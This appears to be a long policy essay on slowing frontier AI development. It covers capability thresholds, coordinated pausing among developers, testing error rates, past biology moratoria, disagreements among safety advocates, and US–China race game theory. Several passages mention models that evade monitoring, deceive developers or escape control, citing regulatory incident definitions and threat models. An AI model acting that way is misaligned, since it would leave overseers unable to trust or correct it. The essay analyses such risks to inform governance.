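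Perplexity has one clear advantage over counting operations, which is that it improves when algorithms do. But it stops at pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback, and much of the recent progress has come from that stage. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's own figures in reply. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining score, yet rose from 130 to 133 to 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. (These comparisons are rough, since the companies measure perplexity on different data.)

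Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still welcomes the idea of shared measures. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), his other two objections are about how companies would respond to the limit. They could adjust training so that the score looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, or shift effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. He would also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

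Kaplan's list is closer to what people fear, but every item on it is harder to measure than perplexity, and a company can't know the results before training. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic had preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete one.

The sensible compromise is to use an easy measure to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what the developer must do next. The EU already has part of this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its size and training data. For the compromise to work, the initial threshold has to be low enough that few dangerous models fall below it, and the definition of capability has to be narrow enough to exclude ordinary products. The clause on deception in the Sanders-Casar bill may be too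 broad to exclude them.

### If a model fails, then what?

Capability can also serve as a trigger, the observable condition that brings a measure into force. An if-then commitment pairs a trigger with a response agreed in advance. For example, if a model can give novices expert-level help with a biological weapon, its developer must not release it without safeguards that reliably block such help. People who disagree about when models will become that capable, or whether they ever will, can still sign the commitment, because those who think the danger is far off expect it to place no burden on them for years.

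California's law requires large developers to write something similar. Each must publish a framework that gives its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities and the protections it will apply, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation for not following it. The law doesn't set the thresholds, so a company can comply easily by setting them very high.

An if-then commitment by one company does nothing about a rival with an equally dangerous model. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI designed a scheme for that problem. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, which came out in 2023, set out five steps:

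1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator tells the other developers, who also stop work on similar models. Nobody publishes related research.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Auditors may help.
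5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett don't specify the danger threshold, the safety threshold or which models count as "similar." The last omission could make the scheme fail, because a rival that wants to carry on will argue that its model has a different architecture or different training data. A company that has fallen behind has a reason to argue the opposite. Alaga and Schuett do suggest setting the safety threshold above the danger threshold, so that a model must pass harder and more varied tests to end a pause than the ones it failed. Otherwise a developer could retrain a model until it barely passed the original test, and everyone would resume.

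Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme, which differ in who, if anyone, can make a company pause. In the weakest, companies pause because of public pressure. In the other three, the companies sign a contract with each other, they all hire the same auditor, or a law requires them to pause. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising. A contract between competitors to stop work might break antitrust law, and separate agreements with one auditor might avoid that problem, though they leave the legal question to specialists.

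### Tests that miss

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Eight dangerous models fail and two pass. Four or five of the 90 safe models also fail, so at least a third of the pauses triggered by failed tests are false alarms, and people will remember those when the next model fails.

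Coordination changes these odds. If five companies have similar dangerous models and each uses its own independent test, the chance that all five tests miss the danger is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five use the same auditor and the same test, and the test has a blind spot, the chance could still be one in five. But independent tests make false alarms more likely. With five safe models, there is a 23% chance that at least one fails its test and stops everybody. A shared auditor should therefore run several quite different tests. A draft might also require the developer of a failed model to stop at once, but its rivals to stop only after a second test confirms the failure.

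The 80% may also be optimistic. Testers find only the capabilities they look for, and a company that runs its own tests can unintentionally run them in a way that keeps its models below the threshold. A pass should let a developer go ahead for a limited time, and later evidence should be grounds for reopening the decision.

### Danger that people expect and danger they have seen

A trigger can depend on what has happened or on what people expect to happen. California's definition of a "critical safety incident," which a company must report within 15 days, depends mostly on what has happened. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in, which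 injured nobody, might well fall outside the definition.

New York uses almost the same definition but sets a shorter deadline. A company has 72 hours to report once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay by keeping an internal investigation open.

The EU's notification rule also covers expected events. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. This works because a provider can easily predict how many operations it will use in training. Dangerous capabilities are harder to predict, so a rule that applies when a company "expects" one can miss a company that is too optimistic to expect any.

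One way to make an expectation checkable is to set the trigger some margin below the score considered dangerous. If a score of 80 on some test is dangerous and the best models have been gaining up to 15 points per generation, then a developer whose current model scores 65 should have its safeguards ready before it trains the next one. Anyone can check whether the model scored 65. If models start gaining more points per generation, the margin has to grow.

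### Who has to prove it

The evidence will often be inconclusive. For example, a model may pass four tests and give an ambiguous result on the fifth. The burden of proof then determines which side prevails, so it can matter more than how the measure describes the danger.

In the EU, the burden of proof depends on whether a model is above the compute threshold. The provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but Article 52, in the text given by Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to reject the argument if the provider fails to demonstrate this. The Commission has to make the case for designating a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A model presumed to pose systemic risk brings its provider extra duties but can stay on the market. The same presumption in a law on pauses would be far more severe.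 Anthropic's October draft instead puts the burden on the government, which has to convince a judge.

California's whistleblower rules offer a useful middle course. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that reporting a danger probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence," that it would have taken the same action without the report. A testing law could work the same way. The regulator would show that a model had probably failed a recognised test, and the developer would then have to show, to the higher standard, that its safeguards dealt with the problem. A company would have to prove that its model was safe only against a danger somebody had found, rather than against every imaginable one.

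### The recombinant DNA moratorium

An exit condition is the stated condition under which a measure is relaxed or ended. Biologists have tried two very different ones.

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. For a third kind, using other animal DNA, the scientists asked only for careful thought.

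The deferral would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. This condition was vague, but the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, seven months after the letter. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes, would stay off limits.

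The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment and banned six classes of experiment. The NIH began relaxing them in 1978, as experience suggested that the hazards were smaller than feared.

The pause ended well partly because the scientists had a meeting to prepare for and could end the pause either by proving the experiments harmless or by containing them well. They were also lucky that the field was small, had attracted little commercial money yet, and used bacteria that researchers could contain with methods they largely understood already. Critics objected that the scientists had judged their own work with little public involvement. An AI pause that ended when the developers agreed among themselves would face the same objection, with much more money at stake.

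### The gain-of-function pause

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. Studies of natural strains could continue unless the researchers expected to enhance the strains. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

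The NIH first identified 21 affected projects and later exempted 10, leaving eight on influenza and three on MERS without funding. So many exemptions suggest that the original wording covered work nobody meant to stop, including efforts to give MERS researchers animals in which to test treatments. The exemptions undid some of the damage, but scientists had already lost time asking for them.

The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy. An advisory board on biosecurity delivered its recommendations in May 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017. It had lasted 38 months, 19 of them after the board had finished. Nothing about the viruses had changed in that time, and the researchers could not speed up the policy they were waiting for.

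A review by the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause. The department judged proposals by eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work as well. By 2021 it had reviewed only three projects. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had never defined "reasonably anticipated". Researchers and funders were deciding for themselves whether their own projects needed a review.

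The government wrote a broader policy in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. His order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The scope had grown from three viruses to any infectious agent or toxin that met a list of conditions, and the NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy. They missed the deadline in September and faced no consequence, since the order didn't lift the suspension if they were late.

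The two biological cases differ in more than their exit conditions, so they are not a fair test of those conditions. Scientists imposed the first pause on themselves and wanted to get back to work. The second, on gain-of-function research, divided virologists bitterly, and experience has never settled how dangerous that research is. But the second pause still shows what can happen when a measure ends only after an agency completes a task and nobody has specified what happens if the agency is late.

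Each simple way to end an AI restriction has a flaw. A fixed date can arrive before the safeguards are ready. A safety standard may be impossible to meet, or worded so loosely that an official under pressure declares it met. The proposed international halt, which has no end date, leaves a great deal to whoever decides when superintelligence is safe to build. A better draft would name a standard, a body to judge whether it has been met and a date for the decision, and would specify what happens if the body doesn't decide. In that case, it seems right for a 60-day waiting period to lapse, but a restriction on a model that has failed a test for biological weapons should continue, with a court or legislature able to force a decision.

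### Questions a draft must answer

1. Could a company tell from the text, before it starts training, whether the measure covers it?
2. Which dangerous model would fall just outside the definition, and which harmless one just inside?
3. Who can change the numbers, how quickly, and what happens to them if nobody does?
4. Do later training, distilled copies and purely internal use count?
5. What exactly triggers the measure, and could an outsider check that it has happened?
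6. If the trigger is something people expect, whose forecast counts?
7. How often will the test miss a dangerous model or fail a safe one, and who can order a second test?
8. When one company has to stop, which others must stop too, and who tells them?
9. Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive?
10. What work may continue, who grants exemptions, and how long may they take?
11. What must be true before the restriction ends, and who judges it?
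12. If that decision is late, does the restriction lapse or continue?

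## Disagreement among people who want caution

People who want caution have to answer these questions together, and so far they haven't managed to. Over nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development. The next day, Berkowitz (2026) described this in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* as a decision to put safety ahead of growth.

The companies were responding to Amodei's September essay. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, reposted it with the words "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised to admit them too. He also said that pacing means going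 "slower than it otherwise could be" rather than stopping, but he didn't say how much slower.

Within days, other people who wanted caution objected to the means. They disputed who should enforce the rules, whether the rules should be binding, whether to wait for China, and whether slowing down was enough.

### Who enforces, and with what power

The company heads had already disagreed about enforcement in July. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, compares plans published by Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single body to set standards. Amodei wanted that body to resemble the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release. Hassabis would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. He thinks the industry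 would probably have to fund the body so that it could afford good staff and enough computing power.

Musk doubts that officials understand the technology well enough to judge a model. He would give competitors a week or two to examine each new model, because they have the skill and "an incentive to keep the others honest." Competitors would also have an incentive to delay a good product, or to go easy on a rival that will soon examine theirs. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators but said "a handful of entities" must not control the effort. He wants other countries and universities to take part.

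Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, distrusts the arrangement more deeply. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. He points out that the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison have a government behind them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf argues that if evaluators earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them, they will eventually apply to join the staff, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people invested in Anthropic. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

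Karpf is right about enforcement, but he goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In September, Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. METR's work since then partly supports both Karpf and Amodei. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which a captured evaluator probably wouldn't have done. But Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see, and no regulator could overrule it.

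The argument about voluntary rules is partly political. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI needn't wait for a law, or for an exemption from antitrust rules, before acting. People who want a law fear that Congress will treat companies' promises as a substitute for one, though none of them object to companies being careful in the meantime. On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that voluntary transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, has the letter on its website (ARI, 2026).

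### China first, or home first

Roll Call reported that Greg Casar, who co-wrote the bill to ban superintelligence, said people in the tech industry and elsewhere had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would start the pause without one. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called instead for an urgent agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards."

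Lifland would combine the two. He would first pause AI research and development, partly as a signal to China, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He thinks a domestic slowdown can't get the risk very low, because that would take many years and the American lead is much shorter. He understands Amodei to believe that it can.

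In the example with three measures, a pause was worth 25*q* - 15, where *q* is the chance that rivals join. Suppose *q* is 0.4 today. If pausing at home raised it to 0.7, the pause would be worth 2.5. If Chinese leaders instead saw a chance to get ahead and *q* fell to 0.3, the pause would be worth -7.5. Casar and his critics could agree about everything else and still disagree about how Beijing would react. Lifland's fallback limits the loss if he is wrong about Beijing's reaction, as long as Americans notice in time and resume.

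### The Alliance for Secure AI and the ban

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, wants binding rules. His group signed the 16 September letter, and two weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September, he gave them credit for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban because "a more measured approach is necessary."

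AI researcher Katja Grace thinks this kind of worry about overdoing it is badly out of proportion. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the stakes of over-regulation are tiny compared with those of under-regulation, and that a badly designed rule will usually just slow things down by accident. She also doubts that people who stopped AI development would forget to restart something so valuable.

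Her argument is strong against someone who fears only delay. It is weaker if a bad rule could move development to a less careful country or into secret projects, because over-regulation could then increase the risk she wants to reduce. Steinhauser's short statement didn't make clear which of these he feared.

### The 2023 and 2025 statements

These disagreements began before September. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement.

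In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, offered the statement to the heads of all the American frontier companies, but none of them signed.

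In Manson's terms, the 2023 statement has a damage condition but no remedy. The 2025 statement includes both a remedy and conditions for ending it, and that was enough to lose the companies' support.

Signatures are a rough guide to what people believe. Someone at a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed in 2025 if he hadn't feared for his career. Another person, who had signed in 2023, liked the condition about safety but rejected the one about public support, pointing out that people had also opposed seatbelts and the smallpox vaccine. An OpenAI employee refused to sign because superintelligence has no agreed definition and he expected a ban to drive development into secrecy.

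### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, divides people who worry about AI safety into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, usually because of capitalism or China, and wants its own company or country to build it first and safely. Camp B thinks people shouldn't race to build it at all. He says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B binding standards like those for medicines.

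This captures a real disagreement about whether racing is acceptable under present conditions, but it is much worse at predicting which policies someone will support.

| | Enforcement | China | How far to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Voluntary steps now, then a law with power to block models | Slow down at home, negotiate alongside | Pacing, no general pause |
| Altman | Companies now, federal framework when it comes | Compatible international approaches | Pacing |
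| Alliance for Secure AI | Binding government standards | Verifiable deal | Short of a ban |
| Lifland | Government power to block models | Pause at home, then negotiate | Pause until high confidence in safety |
| Sanders and Casar | New federal department | Pause at home, seek a treaty | Pause, then a ban on superintelligence |

Amodei belongs in Camp A, since his company is building ever more powerful AI and he didn't sign in 2025. Yet he now asks for a law that would let the government block training, which is a Camp B policy. The Alliance for Secure AI supports the binding standards that Camp B wants, but not the ban.

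The blogger Scott Alexander is harder still to place. His first choice is a global pause, hopefully for decades. But in *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against the view that a careful company must "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" whatever its rivals do. If the world can't agree on a pause, he wants the companies that care most about alignment to lead. They would pause together for as long as their joint lead allowed, perhaps two months or six, and use systems just short of superintelligence for alignment research. They would release one only just before a less careful company overtook them. He admits this is dangerous, but can't think of much better if the race continues.

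Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, finds the plan alarming. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that despite its careful tone, the plan amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build something dangerous before the bad side does. He thinks AI circles in the San Francisco area have gone from seeking large coalitions to relying on small ones. Alexander replies that he prefers a mutual pause that includes governments, and after that a pause among the most careful companies (quoted in Pace, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, 2026).

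Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI organisation Resolution, thinks Alexander has attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a conditional version, in which a company announces that it has stopped training more capable models and moves those staff to alignment and products. If nobody follows, it starts training again. The company would lose some of its lead, but not the whole race. Irving also sees a practical difficulty, because the company has to decide whether others are really responding, and companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence.

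Alexander, Irving and Lifland would all welcome a global pause rather than a race, but they differ about what to do if the pause fails. That disagreement may not be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, attacks Alexander's arguments at length but says that the practical differences are smaller than they first appear.

Camp B is itself divided between people who want to wait until superintelligence is safe and people who never want it. Several people who replied to Tegmark argued that this difference doesn't matter until there is a moratorium. Others thought that talking about camps at all was harmful, because people who feel attacked as a group hold their views more firmly. One cited climate change in the United States, where more people came to doubt the science even as it grew stronger, because the question had become a matter of identity.

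### How a coalition holds together

People who want caution can cooperate without settling all these disagreements. Cass Sunstein, the critic of strong precaution, explained in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people often agree on an outcome while disagreeing about the theory behind it. One person wants to protect an endangered species because people have duties to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it may yield a medicine. All three can vote for the same law without giving up a deep belief. In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed this kind of agreement between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers.

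The groups that signed the letter to the Senate, for example, include the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. All of them endorsed the claim that advanced AI plausibly threatens humanity's existence, but a group that cares mostly about families could sign because it doesn't trust technology companies to set rules for their own products.

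Such an agreement is strained when someone proposes an exception. Suppose a senator offers to support an audit requirement if it applies only to models on public sale. A children's group would lose very little, since children don't use unreleased models, but someone who fears that a model will escape during training would lose nearly everything. The draft has to cover such exceptions before bargaining starts, because the reasons the coalition's members share won't be enough to settle the matter afterwards.

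Vague wording lets people agree on a general aim and leave the particulars open, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did in July. Tegmark defends this approach for the 2025 statement by comparing it to laws against child pornography. He says people first broadly agreed on a ban, and experts then worked out the details, such as who counts as a child. This is a reasonable way to build support, but it can also hide a disagreement about the aim itself. One person who replied to Tegmark welcomed the 2025 statement for ending an alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it. That person thought the two groups had been using the same words for opposite projects.

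A coalition can also take the steps in an order that postpones the hardest one. Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by how feasible he thinks they are. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, comes first. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. The two governments have begun with a more modest step than any of these, a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei applauds. Sequencing lets people with different final goals cooperate on the early steps. It suits those who would be content with these steps better than those who want more, because the coalition may break up once its moderate members are satisfied.

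Bargaining can reduce that danger by writing a later step into the first law. Suppose a law requires tests now and a pause if a model fails them badly. In this invented example, both sides value the tests at 3, and a pause is worth 10 to the radical and -10 to the moderate. The radical puts the chance of a bad failure at 80%, and the moderate puts it at 10%. The package is then worth 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 to the radical and 3 - 0.1 × 10 = 2 to the moderate. Both prefer it to no law, and they can agree because they differ on how likely a bad failure is. The deal lasts only while the moderate puts that chance below 30%, unless the evidence that changes the forecast also makes the pause look more worthwhile.

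Tegmark offers a smaller bargain of this kind to nervous employees. They can promise to sign the 2025 statement if, say, five or ten colleagues also sign, so that nobody has to go first.

### The price of a wider coalition

Many more people worry about jobs, children or the data centres near their homes than mainly fear extinction. Joining with them brings votes, local organisations and the long campaigning experience of unions and churches. Grace thinks experts are too nervous about involving the public, whom they treat as wild and unpredictable once roused.

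The main drawback is that these groups want different remedies. A limit on chatbots for children doesn't affect a model that a company uses only for research. Retraining workers doesn't make a model safer, and a slower rollout of AI in offices might not affect research. Stopping a data centre restricts computing power, but the company may build it elsewhere, which would satisfy a town that objects to noise and electricity bills. Every extra demand also takes up negotiating time and brings new opponents. The Senate letter limited this problem by leaving child chatbot rules out of its minimum demands and mentioning them only as something that deserved attention.

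Hiding motives can also damage trust. If a campaigner privately fears extinction but talks in public only about electricity bills, her new allies may feel used when they find out. Campaigners could instead admit their different motives and agree on one measure that serves several of them. Independent audits could be such a measure if the auditors looked at harm to children as well as loss of control.

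An even wider coalition formed on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." It accuses the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, quietly weakening its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, write that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The share sale went ahead and raised a record sum of over $81 billion.

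The signatories include Tegmark, Irving, Nate Soares and the leaders of the campaign group PauseAI. They also include the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the head of the Authors Guild, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said they "disagree on almost everything," as Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'*.

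Verdon and PauseAI could agree on the statement because it judges a company and proposes no law. It urges people to reject Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but the two could hardly support the same legislation. A coalition like this can damage a reputation or help to block a bill that all its members dislike, but it would probably split if it tried to draft one. It also sets people who want a pause against the company head with the most detailed published plan for slowing down, whose support they may need in Congress.

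### Whether radical demands help moderate allies

Campaigners often hope that a radical group will make its moderate allies look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. By this reasoning, Sanders and Casar's ban helps the Alliance for Secure AI even though the Alliance won't endorse it. But a radical group can also hurt its allies if the public blames the whole movement for its most extreme members.

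The sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments, 2,772 participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement. The researchers varied the description of a second group in the same movement. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda did not have this effect. So the experiments give little support to the hope that a peaceful demand for a ban will make a demand for tests more popular.

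Evidence from real protests is mixed. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was larger among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, but the study had no comparison group, because everyone surveyed had lived through the same weeks.

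Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) had something closer to an experiment, because riots broke out in Barcelona in 2016 while a survey was under way. People who answered after the riots were about 12 percentage points less likely to support the 15-M movement, which opposed austerity, than those who answered before. Respondents were judging the whole movement rather than a moderate group within it, so the two results can both be true. A moderate group might gain slightly on a radical one while their common cause loses much more support.

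A 1975 experiment on bargaining is more relevant to the question about demands. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for a day, and only 17% agreed. When the researchers first asked for two years of weekly volunteering, which everyone refused, 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. But in a follow-up, a different person made the smaller request after the large one had failed, and only about 11% said yes, compared with 32% of those who heard just the small request. With about 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the large request helped.

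The students seem to have been returning a concession, an effect that depends on the same person making both requests. If legislators behave similarly, Sanders and Casar could gain by asking for a ban and settling for mandatory tests, while the Alliance would gain nothing from their request for a ban. But a legislator bargaining over a bill is in a very different position from a student asked for a favour, so the zoo-trip study is only weak evidence of how legislators would respond.

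## Opposition from outside and the replies to it

On 22 September 2026, ten days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would refuse any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn about AI to those who warned about global warming, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures, but the United States and China had not joined them.

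Trump thinks the danger is largely imaginary. Other opponents take the danger seriously but still don't want to slow down, and their arguments are harder to answer.

### Slowing down could hand China the lead

Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump also promised the United States would continue to lead the world in AI. Many people who want that lead argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them, and the world will get equally dangerous AI under a worse government. Even some supporters of pacing accept part of this argument. In May, Anthropic wrote in *2028* (2026) that it was essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments.

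Carlsmith examines this argument with illustrative probabilities. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, perhaps because the rival is less careful, and 10% if neither country rushes.

He doesn't put numbers on the outcomes people would survive to see, so the following values are invented. Suppose Americans value a world led by the United States at 100, a world led by China at 40, a world that neither dominates at 70, and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the loser never builds superintelligence. The expected values for Americans are:

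| | China goes slowly | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| United States goes slowly | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| United States rushes | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | half of 50 + half of 16 = 33 |

If China rushes, the United States should rush too, because its payoff is 33 if it rushes and 16 if it goes slowly. This is the race argument, and it is correct with these numbers. But if China goes slowly, the United States does better by also going slowly, with a payoff of 63 rather than 50, because winning the race isn't worth an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk.

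Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, so a hunter should go after the stag only if the other will too. If Chinese leaders see the mirror image of the table, it is stable for both countries to rush and also for both to go slowly, since in either case neither country gains by changing course alone.

People more often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to go slowly together. Carlsmith's probabilities can produce that game too. If Americans think a world led by China is no better than extinction, and value the shared world at 50, then going slowly together is worth 45 to them and rushing alone is still worth 50. If they value the shared world halfway between an American-led world and a Chinese-led one, the game becomes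 a prisoner's dilemma when they value the Chinese-led world at less than about 11.

Which game the two countries are playing also depends on how much a joint slowdown reduces the risk of extinction. With the original values, it is a stag hunt if slowing down together brings the risk below about 29%, and a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is still between 29% and 53%. Above 53%, the two countries would be better off racing than slowing down together. So people who doubt that safety research will make much progress have less reason to want a mutual pause, even if they are very worried about AI.

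Carlsmith points out that the game can also be easier than a stag hunt. Suppose that when both countries rush, both build superintelligence, and each system may escape control independently of the other. The chance that people survive both is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so rushing against a rushing rival is worth 0.2 × 70 = 14, while going slowly is worth 16. Each country should then go slowly whatever the other does.

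### False beliefs and poor inspection

These results assume that both governments understand the danger. Suppose one of them believes that the risk of extinction is 5% whatever anyone does. It then values rushing alone at 95, and going slowly together and racing together at 66.5 each. It will rush, and it won't see any point in a treaty. Carlsmith notes that this is worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games the players at least want an agreement.

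Trump's public statements are close to this position. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" after Amodei's September essay. Evidence about the danger might change his mind, but evidence that China would keep its promises probably wouldn't. The reverse is true for someone who already fears extinction.

Carlsmith's probabilities also involve a belief that is likely false. If each country thinks its own superintelligence would carry a 50% risk and the other's 60%, at least one of them is wrong.

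Even two well-informed governments may race if they don't trust each other. With the values in the table, the United States should go slowly only if it thinks China is at least 57% likely to do the same. Inspection can lower that threshold. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a Chinese violation early enough for the United States to resume without losing ground. Cheating would then hurt the United States much less on average, so it should go slowly if it thinks China is more than 21% likely to comply. But false alarms from inspectors could start the race both countries were trying to avoid.

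In the prisoner's dilemma version, inspection also has to make cheating unattractive. A country that cheats undetected gets 50, while one that is caught ends up in a race worth 25. Keeping the agreement is worth 45, so a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the other country would respond by resuming the race. Imperfect inspection can therefore work, although real governments may overestimate their chances of hiding a project.

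### Amodei's condition for a pause

On 6 December Amodei applied this reasoning to a pause. He wrote that the American industry shouldn't pause alone, but that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause" that included China (quoted in The News International, *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). He thinks the chance of China joining is "very low" but adds that "we should try" (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026).

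Anthropic had already taken a similar position in June. Quartz (2026) reports that the company opposed stopping alone because this would only change which company led. A credible slowdown would require several well-funded companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others.

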